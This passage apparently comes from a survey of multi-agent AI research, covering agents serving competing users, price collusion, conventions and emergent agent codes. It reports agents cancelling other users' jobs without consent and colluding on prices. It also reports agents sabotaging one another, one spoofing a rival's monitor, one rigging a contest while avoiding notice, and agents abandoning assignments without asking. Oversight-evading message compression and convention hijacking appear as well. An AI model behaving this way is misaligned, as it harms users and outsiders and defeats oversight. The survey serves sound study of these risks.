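
The Fermat agents all worked towards one theorem, but agents that share an office calendar or a computing budget may each work for a different user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when these users' requests compete. In each scenario, it compared a team of agents, one per user, to a single coordinator agent that served everyone.

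They built four environments. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four agents each had to get a software change into a release before a deadline, with too little testing capacity for all four. In the third, a fully booked clinic had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments, and a separate agent represented each caller. In the fourth, personal assistants arranged group meals or trips. All but the software release environment make up a benchmark called MAMUBench, which has 74 scenarios.

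The table shows results for two Claude models when the team's agents could send messages. The budget and release figures are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Environment | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
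| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The test for the personal assistants was whether the final order or booking met one user's specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator did this about twice as often as the team.

With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without the owner's agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, but the score measures the total value of completed work and doesn't count the annoyance of a researcher whose job someone else's agent cancelled.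 Paliskara and colleagues used a Claude model to judge whether the owner had agreed, and they did not compare its judgements with people's.

Teams didn't always need messages. Без them, Opus 5 teams sharing the computing budget reached only 7% of the best value. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without messages, by 81.0% to 69.5% on the runs that both completed, and four of the five models did at least as well without them. Agents in the clinic could learn what others had found by reading shared patient notes. The environments differ in many other ways, so the notes may not be the whole explanation, but the result suggests that a good common record can replace much of the conversation between agents. Such a record also gives an overseer one place to look.

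### Fixes that didn't transfer

Appointing a lead with no jobs of its own to direct the others worked well for the computing budget. Every version of this arrangement beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value for resources used, the team beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight.

In the hardest version of the software release, adding a lead without guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's result from 65% of the best value to 38%, and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55% to 44%. Every agent had already been told to let the least important change slip, but each was acting for a user who wanted a change included. The agents needed to know which change was the least important. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority reached 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5 agents reached 95% when they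 were also told to drop the last item. These variants had only about five runs per scenario, though the differences are large.

In the clinic, agents often failed to act on facts they had. When information arrived over several calls, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end for 80% of the patients Opus 5 teams missed. Agents tended to offer a later date or other advice instead of moving a routine appointment. The most effective instructions told them not to do that, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5.

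The improved teams overtook the coordinator in both settings, but the comparison favours them because the release coordinator never learnt the manager's order of priority and the clinic coordinator didn't have the extra instructions. The results show that a team can recover from its losses, but not that it would beat an equally well-instructed single agent.

The personal assistants often placed orders before seeing the user's request. In runs that ended in an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that placed it 94% to 99% of the time, but that agent had seen the message by then in only 47% to 67% of runs. Agents that had seen the message honoured the request in 56% to 68% of runs, compared with 19% to 36% for those that hadn't. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule in the ordering system that blocked checkout until the agent had read its waiting messages.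 This fixed 73.1% of the failures for Opus 5 and 62.3% for Sonnet 5, while rerunning the cases without any change fixed 45.5% and 30.3%. Letting only a lead agent check out was no better than rerunning them unchanged.

Those figures suggest that reading a team's messages is not always enough to monitor it. Someone reading the log would have seen the request arrive in nearly every run, but could not have told without further information that the agent acted before reading it.

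### What groups organise for themselves

The AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, gives some idea of what agents do when they have months to develop their own arrangements, which short experiments can't show. Kozobarich (2026), who followed the project as an outside observer, describes it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 working eight hours a day. They have a group chat, email, shared documents and their own computers, and they spend one to three weeks on each goal, such as running a merchandise shop.

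After every 40 actions, a Village agent has to decide what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent summarises it and carries on from the summary. Either step may keep a conclusion but drop the doubts attached to it. An agent might later read, wrongly, that it checked a document thoroughly, believe it and pass it on, and other agents may then build on the error.

The agents have responded by writing many handoff notes, onboarding guides and lists of lessons learnt, without a designer telling them to. But they seldom consult them. They don't point new agents to the guides, and they rediscover lessons they had already recorded. Even with a tool for searching the Village's history, they don't routinely use these records.

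TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents have limited lifespans and compete for scarce resources, is a more hopeful case. Its agents developed cooperative norms, a division of labour and attempts at government. They could also leave writings for later agents. Kozobarich explains that these writings made knowledge more stable when later agents read, changed and combined them, but did little when nobody used them. The Fermat agents, by contrast, had to consult the graph on Prove2Me to find out what to do next.

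This plausibly explains why one written record worked and another didn't, but observing the Village can't establish it. The Village has no comparison group whose agents must read the handbook before starting work. Its goals and number of agents have also changed over time, so an observer can't easily separate the effects of the memory system from those of the models or the tasks. TerraLingua compares different conditions, which makes its evidence stronger on this point, although it relies on an AI system to interpret much of what the agents did. Its results also come from a world whose survival rules wouldn't apply in an office or laboratory.

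### How much structure to impose

A designer should first ask whether the job divides well enough to need a team. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. In each team, a lead agent handed out parts of the task and assembled the results. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and their scores differed significantly from the single agents' in only one of the four comparisons. The money may be better spent on more reasoning by one agent.

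When a task can be divided, how it is divided matters more than the number of roles. Anthropic has found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a definite product. Proving a lemma suits this arrangement very well. Agents do worse as long-term colleagues with no clear hierarchy. Assigning roles doesn't by itself divide the work this cleanly. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 agents different roles and abilities in an online role-playing game. The best of four models succeeded on 52.0% of tasks, and teams still confused their roles and lost track of shared plans. Most of the models were small, so stronger ones may do better.

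If a computer can reliably test every piece of work, the designer can let agents choose their own methods and divide the work as they like, because a bad choice will usually waste time rather than corrupt the result. Without such a test, a mistake can spread through the team, as it does in the Village, so the designer has more reason to require agents to record their evidence along with their conclusions and to read each other's evidence before acting.

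If all the agents on a team act for one principal (a person or organisation), a lead agent can have the final word in a conflict, but if they act for several, the lead has to disappoint someone. The lead dividing the computing budget was instructed to rank requests by value and told that "A zero allocation is a normal, defensible outcome", so a researcher could end the night with nothing. Users would have to agree beforehand to give the lead that authority, and Paliskara and colleagues caution that shared workspaces may have no lead. A rule that makes agents read their messages before placing an order requires much less agreement, because it doesn't determine whose request should win.

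## Steering what agents coordinate on

A team of agents can coordinate well and still harm people outside the team. If the agents set prices for rival shops, for instance, their coordination may raise prices for customers. A designer, or someone with worse aims, can influence what agents coordinate on by changing their incentives, choosing the partners they train with, or changing the conventions they settle into.

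### Two sellers and a high price

Suppose two sellers each buy an item for 10 per unit and can charge either 16 or 18. A hundred buyers want one each. They all go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match.

| Prices | Profit of seller A | Profit of seller B | Total cost to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 18 | 400 | 400 | 1,800 |
| A charges 16, B charges 18 | 600 | 0 | 1,600 |
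| A charges 18, B charges 16 | 0 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Both charge 16 | 300 | 300 | 1,600 |

If the sellers meet only once, each earns more by charging 16, whatever the other charges. If the other charges 18, a seller earns 600 by charging 16 instead of 400 by charging 18. If the other charges 16, it earns 300 by charging 16 instead of nothing by charging 18. Both therefore charge 16, and the buyers save 200 compared with what they would pay if both charged 18.

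When sellers meet every day, undercutting gains a seller 200 on the first day, but if its rival then charges 16 for good, it loses 100 on every later day. It breaks even after three days and is worse off from the fourth. Sellers that expect to keep meeting therefore have a reason to stay at 18, and they can do so without discussing it, as long as each can see the other's price and respond.

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public listings board.

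Matching prices alone don't prove collusion. Sellers with identical costs will also end up at the same price, close to what they paid, if they compete as hard as they can. Anthropic describes the result as collusion but doesn't report how high the prices were or how many games it ran. So the experiment is better evidence that agents can align their prices without messages than of how much buyers would lose.

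Other research also suggests that buyers would lose. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that LLM agents in markets with few sellers quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, partly to avoid price wars. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) discusses an earlier simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which much simpler learning algorithms also kept prices high and punished any price cut with a temporary price war. Over 1,000 runs with identical settings, the algorithms settled on different prices depending on their earlier interactions.

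There may be no messages behind such prices for an overseer to read. Readable messages are not enough to detect harmful coordination, so overseers also need to look at what agents do and whom it harms. Anagnou and Salge suggest testing a pattern by removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another. In half of the runs of Anthropic's game, an experimenter could hide the listings board from the sellers. Lower prices in those runs would suggest that the sellers had been holding one another to the higher price. If prices stayed the same, each seller might have reached that price by itself.

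### Changing what pays

Anagnou and Salge also give an example in which a market's rules matter more than traders' intentions. Trading firms race to react to price changes a few milliseconds before their rivals. A dedicated cable cut a signal's round trip between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. A firm that held back would lose trades to the others, so asking firms to slow down would achieve little. The economists who modelled this race argue that it would disappear if exchanges processed orders in frequent batches, because a tiny lead would then be worth much less.

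The price table suggests that a marketplace could similarly discourage collusion by delaying the information that sellers receive about each other. If a seller took five days to notice and answer a price cut, the rival that made the cut would gain 200 on each of those days. It would take ten more days at the lower price for the rival to lose that gain, so undercutting would be much more tempting. However, buyers need current prices to find the best offer, and sellers can pose as buyers.

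Fish and colleagues found that seemingly innocuous phrases in agents' prompts also had a substantial effect on how far prices rose above the competitive level. A developer can therefore reduce collusion simply by rewording the prompt, but could also increase it without intending to, and a regulator reading the prompt might see nothing wrong.

Incentives can also organise useful work. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to work on each stage of a task. Agents that help to complete the task earn money and get more chances to act, while agents that keep doing irrelevant things lose money and may eventually have to leave. A division of labour develops without anyone assigning roles. These agents earn money by helping with the task, as the designers wanted, whereas agents in the sellers' market could also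 earn it by making buyers pay more.

### When agents gain by lying

Incentives also affect whether agents tell one another the truth. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small neural networks to move around a grid and exchange numerical messages. In one task, six agents had to visit every free cell, and an agent earned a reward for entering a cell that none had visited. At first, each agent's training took account of everyone's rewards. Blumenkamp and Prorok then replaced one agent with another that learnt only from its own reward, and left the rest unchanged.

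The table shows average scores. In the split version of the task, only cells on one side of the grid counted. In the path-finding task, 16 agents had to reach their own destinations without blocking one another.

| Task | Selfish agent: no messages | Selfish agent: with messages | Selfish agent: after the others retrain | Others: original team | Others: facing its messages | Others: after retraining |
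|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting cells | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Visiting cells, split | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 | 52.9 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Path-finding | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 | 29.1 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Being able to send messages more than doubled the selfish agent's score in every task. To find out what it was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on the cooperative agents' messages to reconstruct what a sender had seen. The cooperative agents' messages were truthful, but the selfish agent's were false, even though nobody had rewarded it for lying. For example, it misreported which cells it had covered, and the others changed their routes as a result. When the agents worked in separate areas and had nothing to compete for, its messages gave it no advantage.

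The advantage also disappeared once the other agents resumed training. The selfish agent then did worse than it had without messages. This is encouraging, but Blumenkamp and Prorok left open what would happen if both sides kept adapting to each other.

More recent experiments by Anthropic suggest that LLM agents may also deceive one another when their goals conflict. Researchers asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging each other's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program report that it was the TypeScript version, so that a rival's monitoring tool would leave it alone. The agents eventually agreed to a truce in 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus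 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all.

Anthropic also tested how well agents notice lies. A listener made a series of decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The listener was not warned that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. In a test of choosing routes, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Better models help, but so does overlap between the reports. If only one agent can see a fact, even a careful listener can't check that agent's report against another.

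### Training with varied partners

Rewriting the rules isn't always possible, so researchers have also looked for ways to train agents to cooperate under the existing ones. The sellers in the price table are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the other even though both would earn more if neither did. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google trained agents in a repeated version of this dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). In each of 100 rounds, two agents chose whether to cooperate or defect. They earned 1 point each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 points and its partner lost 1.

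Agents that learn this game only by playing one another often end up always defecting. Weis and colleagues had small neural networks play half their games against another learner and half against simple players with fixed strategies. Each fixed player had its own random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Learners did not know which kind of partner they had and could judge only from its moves. The learners came to cooperate with one another under both training methods that Weis and colleagues tried.

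The agents come to cooperate by extorting each other. Training with varied partners teaches an agent to adjust its play during a game, for instance by exploiting a partner that puts up with anything and cooperating with one that retaliates. But an agent that adjusts can be extorted. When Weis and colleagues trained a new agent against an agent like this, the new agent learnt to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. They then made two such extorting agents play each other. Each pressured the other to cooperate, and further training strengthened this behaviour in both.

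Cooperation collapsed when the researchers removed the fixed players, and also when they told the learners at the start of each game who their partner was. An agent that already knows its partner's strategy doesn't need to work it out during the game, so it never learns to adjust in ways a partner can influence.

Weis and colleagues think that the method should extend to large language models, which already adapt to what they read and train on very varied material. Results from a game with two moves aren't enough to assume this, and one of the two training methods was unstable even there. When the researchers used it to train two extorting agents against each other, the agents sometimes went back to defecting. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, Anthropic's LLM agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. That result doesn't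 test the training method, but it suggests that being able to adapt during a conversation isn't enough to produce cooperation.

A more serious difficulty is that cooperation between two players may harm a third. In the price table, the sellers cooperate by charging 18. Training that makes agents better at cooperating could therefore make pricing agents better at colluding, and the game that Weis and colleagues used has no buyers who could be harmed. A designer would have to include the effects on outsiders in the reward, or use such training only where outsiders have little at stake. Varied partners may still be useful because they can help agents keep a language that newcomers understand.

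### How a group acquires a preference

When several options are equally good, incentives don't determine which one a group chooses. In Ashery and colleagues' letter game, groups favoured some letters even though every match earned the same 100 points.

To find out where such a preference comes from, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B picked M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, which is not significantly different from half. They picked it 48.7% of the time in the second encounter and 56.3% in the third.

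The reason is that the model treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, chose M next about 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. This gave M a small lead. Other agents then met M more often, so M succeeded more often, and agents almost always repeat a choice that has just succeeded. Testing a single agent before its first encounter would have shown nothing unusual.

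In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with word pairs related to social stereotypes. They measured how likely each of four models was to choose either word after every possible recent history, and used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. Single agents of all four models had almost the same preference between "her" and "his". In groups of 24, however, Qwen and Phi agents tended to settle on "her", while GPT and Llama agents tended to settle on "his". Groups could also reverse an individual preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay".

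Chance mattered less as groups grew, and above a certain size the agents settled on the same word every time. Two agents were enough for some combinations of model and words, while others needed around 10,000. A pilot with a handful of agents can therefore be a poor guide to a large deployment. But a large group's behaviour may be easier to predict if someone has tested or simulated it at that size.

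Flint and colleagues include all three original experimenters, so their study isn't an independent replication. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also reports a game in which 24 GPT-4o agents settled on one option despite having no initial reason to favour any. It too found that larger populations make the outcome less random.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents are developing conventions at all. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it was familiar. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it, but they were worse at predicting that a whole group would converge. In a reply, Ashery and colleagues observe that the models they asked answered as if they were playing against one partner, not a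 population. If each pair stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would use different letters and the group would never agree.

That answers the objection that the result was trivial, but it can't rule out that the models' training data influenced it. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge a similar problem with people, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. Where a convention came from may matter less to a designer than whether anyone can change it.

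### Changing a convention with a few agents

Ashery and colleagues tested this by starting groups in complete agreement on one letter and making some members play the other letter every time. Once enough agents were committed to the other letter, everyone else switched. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% figure comes from a group of 48, so it amounts to about one agent. The agents in that group also had a shorter memory than those in the others, which makes the extremes hard to compare. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter with no committed agents at all. In similar experiments with people, the share was about 25%.

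In these games any agent could meet any other, but real systems often have a few agents that deal with nearly everyone. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents in which some had many more contacts than others. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were scattered at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions.

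The network sometimes determined which convention won. GPT agents choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" when all 10,000 could meet one another. When each had only four fixed contacts, they settled on "he" in 95% of runs.

An operator who discovers a harmful convention could therefore place a few agents that use a better one in well-connected positions, which would take much less work than retraining the whole population. In the price table, a single seller that always charged 16 would leave the other with no reason to stay at 18. An attacker could use the same method, and Passaro and colleagues point out that it requires no tampering with other agents or their messages. An overseer reading the messages would see only agents using an ordinary word. The overseer would learn more by checking which agents never switch conventions and how many others they deal with.

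These percentages aren't safety margins for real systems, because the simulations used four older models, two options and a memory of five encounters, and the results varied greatly between models and word pairs. In 27 of the simulated conditions, the convention held until at least 95% of the agents were committed to the alternative. The two options were also equally rewarding, and agents that benefit from a convention may be harder to move away from it.

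### Who decides what counts as beneficial

A company can set the incentives and conventions of its own agents. When agents act for different people, it's less clear who should set them. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. The next time, fewer boats will turn back. Bariach and Law argue that well-behaved agents could face the same disadvantage as the boats that turned back, and that developers should work as seriously on the conditions in which agents meet as on the agents themselves. This fits the evidence from pricing, where each agent was only doing the task it was given.

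*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026), by one of the researchers behind the letter game, is about who has the authority to set those conditions. A user who tells an agent to make a purchase has authorised that purchase, but thousands of such deals can produce standard terms and going prices that nobody authorised and that later users have to accept. Baronchelli cites a warning by researchers at Google DeepMind that markets of agents are likely to develop by accident and affect the human economy.

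He expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide the powers among separate institutions, as in existing markets, where an exchange runs the trading, a regulator investigates abuses, and a court hears complaints. He judges any arrangement by whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the power to remedy the harm.

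People may not complain about a bad deal because they may not know they got one. Baronchelli describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In some runs, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger agents got better deals. For example, the same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. People with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as people with stronger agents did. Someone other than the users would have had to compare the results to find the difference.

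Outsiders also can't rely on agents to make fair rules for themselves. In several of the runs where three Mythos 5 agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The two losing agents accepted the result, which was much better than sabotage, but they abandoned their assignments without asking the people who had set them.

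## When and why agents' messages stop being readable

The Rust agent's attempt to bias the contest was easy to spot because the agent wrote its reasoning in ordinary English. Agents that work together for a long time sometimes stop writing that way. A designer who knows what causes this can predict which teams are at risk and check them early.

### How a sentence becomes a code

Suppose one agent checks deliveries at a warehouse and another pays the suppliers. The table shows how the first agent's message about a short delivery might change over several weeks.

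| Message | Characters | What the receiver must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Please hold the payment to this supplier because the delivery was two boxes short. | 82 | English |
| Hold payment, two boxes short. | 30 | Which supplier and delivery the message concerns |
| Hold, 2 short | 13 | Also that the message concerns payments and boxes |
| H2 | 2 | Also that H means "hold" and the number counts missing boxes |

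Messages start to become unreadable when agents repeat the same task. After a hundred deliveries, both agents know that every message concerns the invoice they have open, so the sender can leave out some words without changing what the receiver does. It has a reason to do so if long messages take time or cost money. An agent that later finds a short form such as "H2" in its notes will probably use it again, since language models tend to continue in the style of the text in front of them.

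Agents' messages can usually be shortened a lot. *EcoLANG*, a 2025 method for shortening agents' messages in social simulations, is based on the observation that agents are wordier and more repetitive than people when they express the same intention. *When LLMs Develop Languages* reports that models reasoned with about the same accuracy in short symbolic codes while producing three to six times fewer tokens.

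Readability doesn't fall at the same rate as length. Anyone who knows the warehouse can follow the first three messages, even though the third is less than a sixth as long as the first. Only the last message depends on a convention the agents made up. Someone who checks the log while the messages are only getting shorter may see nothing wrong.

A convention like this also has to be used often enough to make up for the length of its explanation. "From now on, H means hold and the number is how many boxes are missing" takes 70 characters, and each use of the code saves 11 compared with "Hold, 2 short", so there is a net saving from the seventh use. A code for a problem that comes up twice would save nothing overall, so a team that does the same job every day is more likely to drift into code than one whose jobs keep changing.

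When an agent summarises its notes to save space, as those in the AI Village do, it could keep a code such as "H2" but drop the sentence that defined it. The agent would still be able to act on the code, but a person reading its notes could no longer find the reason for what it did.

*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) uses a 2006 model, the Naming Game, to explain how one expression can take over a whole group. Two agents meet, and one proposes a name for something. If the other already has that name on its list, both delete all the competing names. If not, the other adds it. Over many meetings, one name can replace the rest, as one letter did in Ashery and colleagues' game.

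Baronchelli and Damon Centola found much the same with people in 2015. When anyone in the group could meet anyone else, one name for a face spread until everybody used it. When people had fewer contacts, different local names could survive. A company with many separate teams of agents might therefore end up with several kinds of shorthand, and a person who had learnt one might still not understand another team's messages.

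### GlossoGen

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the process under controlled conditions. Their platform, GlossoGen, gives LLM agents tasks that they can solve only by exchanging messages. By default, the agents can't run code or reach anything outside the platform. GlossoGen records everything they write, and other researchers can repeat the experiments.

One task is a version of the spot-the-difference puzzle. Another is about a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours and has fallen dangerously ill on Earth. As Schmidt Sciences describes it, a stranger who knows nothing about Veyru medicine is with the patient, and an expert doctor is on the phone. The stranger has to report the symptoms and how the patient responds to each treatment, and the doctor has to explain what to do. The longer they take, the worse the patient gets. Using an invented patient also helps the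 experiment, because the models can't simply borrow medical abbreviations from their training text.

The agents began in plain English and developed new vocabularies and grammars over repeated rounds. In one experiment, an instruction shrank over several rounds from a full English sentence to "@D8fB", which the other agent understood and acted on. Nobody had told the agents to write in code, and they had no reason to hide their messages.

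A five-character code can replace a full sentence once both agents know what it means. If each of the four characters after the @ can be a digit or a capital or small letter, there are 62⁴, or about 14.8 million, possible codes, which is more than a repeated task is likely to need. The original sentence was long because the agents had not yet agreed on a code.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the languages were compositional, meaning that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts. They were also morphologically productive, so agents could combine pieces of words to make new ones, as English speakers do by adding "un-" or "-able" to a verb. In an invented example, if "D8" stood for a treatment and "fB" for the side of the cube to apply it to, an agent could combine "D8" with the code for another side and its partner would understand immediately. This helps the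 agents handle new situations, but it also means that a list of the expressions used so far will not cover the ones they use later.

### What the agents needed

According to ummid.com's *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), new languages appeared only when the agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently, ran on the most capable current models, and could talk between rounds. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call this talk between rounds a "postmortem", and agents can use it to agree on conventions.

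The postmortem probably matters because it lets the agents agree on changes between rounds, without putting the patient at risk. An agent that shortens a message without warning during an emergency may confuse its partner, and the confusion will waste far more time than the shorter message saves. The agents also have to explain a new code in terms that both already understand, so the record of these discussions is probably the best place for a person to look for the key. A designer could slow the drift by removing the discussions, but the agents would then lose a chance to learn from their mistakes.

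Once agents have a code, removing what led them to invent it would probably not get rid of it. Newcomers actively learnt the languages by seeing them in use, and even weaker models that could not have invented a language could learn one. A developer might therefore test a weak model, find that it uses only English, and then see it adopt a code after joining a team with a stronger model. Replacing a team's members one at a time wouldn't restore English either, if each new member learnt from those who remained.

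A weaker model can learn a language that people can't understand, perhaps partly because it takes part in the conversation. When it joins the team, it can try an expression and find out from the response whether it used the expression correctly. A person reading the log afterwards can't do this, but might understand more by joining in.

A language can also change when agents pass it on. In *Searching for Structure*, artificial languages became easier to learn as LLMs passed them from one generation to the next, but some ended up with degenerate vocabularies, in which a single word covers several meanings. A translation that was right for the first generation could then be wrong for a later one.

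It is still unclear whether these are new languages or just encoded English. If "@D8fB" stands for one English sentence, a person needs only a codebook to read it. The evidence that the parts can be recombined rules out a list of whole sentences, but it doesn't rule out encoded English, because the parts of English can be recombined too. Better evidence of a new language would be a word for a category that English has no word for, or a grammatical rule that English lacks and that agents apply correctly to new cases. The answer affects how hard translation will be, but it matters less to an overseer deciding today whether to let the agents continue, because neither kind of message is readable without help.

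### Emergence World

GlossoGen's agents had a narrow task and a deadline. Emergence, a company in New York, gave its agents much more freedom. The second run of its Emergence World experiment put 80 agents into eight simulated worlds for 16 days, with ten agents and the same rules in each world. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents could visit more than 34 places and use over 120 tools. They had real news, New York's actual weather, a central bank, a reputation system and a market for attention.

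The table shows Fernández de Lis's figures for the share of messages that human reviewers could not follow. For the three models at the top, the share reached these levels within the first few days, so the figures are not averages over the whole run.

| World | Share of messages reviewers could not follow |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Nearly 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 40% |
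| DeepSeek v4 Pro | About 20% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Under 5% for almost the whole run |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Under 5% for almost the whole run |
| Grok 4.3 | World collapsed on the fourth day |

These differences may be weak evidence about the models. Emergence ran each world only once, and the ten agents in a world read one another's messages all day, so they are not independent tests. If one agent starts writing in metaphors and the others copy it, the figure for that whole world rises. A second run of the GPT world might have stayed as readable as Mistral's.

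The researchers worked out what some of the expressions meant. In the mixed world, agents used "cold read" 1,472 times for a check by someone with no stake in the outcome. GPT agents used "clean null" 863 times for a verified absence of any signal, which they treated as evidence. Claude agents used "name-first" 1,065 times for taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it. Agents also warned around 5,000 times that "the ledger remembers", meaning that past actions would count against an agent.

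Most of these terms are about trust and evidence. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) suggests this is because agents with a reputation to lose have more occasion to develop words for trust. If so, a designer can guess what a team's jargon will be about from what the system makes the agents discuss most often. The agents in the warehouse, for example, would invent words for missing boxes.

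Messages can contain new expressions and still be readable. SmarterArticles attributes "the ledger remembers" to a Mistral agent, yet reviewers could follow almost everything in the Mistral world. A reader can roughly guess what the phrase means on first seeing it. Counting new expressions would be a poor substitute for having someone read the messages.

Memory probably played a large part in preserving the expressions. The run used close to 50 billion tokens over more than 850,000 model calls, or nearly 59,000 tokens per call. No agent writes that much in one turn, so most of it must have been text the agents read before answering, probably including their own past messages.

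### What the percentages measure

The percentages depend on the judgement of the people who read the messages, and SmarterArticles describes much of the conversation as impenetrable on first reading. A reviewer who has learnt what "clean null" means can follow a message that a newcomer can't. A reviewer who started on the first day could therefore score the same messages quite differently from one who started on the tenth.

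Reviewers may also think they understand a message when they don't. To an actor, a "cold read" is a performance of an unprepared script, and fortune-tellers use a "cold reading" to make guesses about a stranger seem like knowledge. A reviewer with either meaning in mind could misread the agents' message without hesitating. Ordinary words with new meanings may therefore be a more dangerous kind of drift than strings like "@D8fB", which nobody would think they understood. A measure that counts only the messages people find confusing will miss this kind of drift.

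Other researchers could settle some of this by giving the messages to new readers. By late September 2026, Emergence had published replays of each world, the agents' profiles and constitution, and the configuration files, but not yet the full transcripts behind the language findings. Without them, nobody outside the company can measure how much a glossary would have helped the reviewers, or check whether "cold read" kept the same meaning in all 1,472 uses.

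### Secret language or compression

Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) presented the result as secrecy. The headline on Fernández de Lis's article also presented the agents as trying to shut humans out. SmarterArticles argues that the messages are compressed rather than encrypted. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, while compression shortens it by leaving out what the receiver can fill in.

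The evidence is against deliberate secrecy. Emergence didn't tell its agents to invent expressions or reward them for doing so, and Baronchelli points out that nobody has shown the agents were trying to hide their conversations. GlossoGen's agents developed much more opaque messages even though they had nobody to hide them from. Fernández de Lis reports episodes of deliberate deception in Emergence World, but an agent can deceive others in plain English, so these episodes don't explain the jargon.

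SmarterArticles supports its own reading with a Claude agent's description of a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The phrase makes sense once you know that "cold hands" are independent reviewers, but it saves little space. "A paper that passed three independent reviews and improved each time" is only five characters longer. The agent seems to have used a metaphor that its group liked, and saving space can't have been much of a reason.

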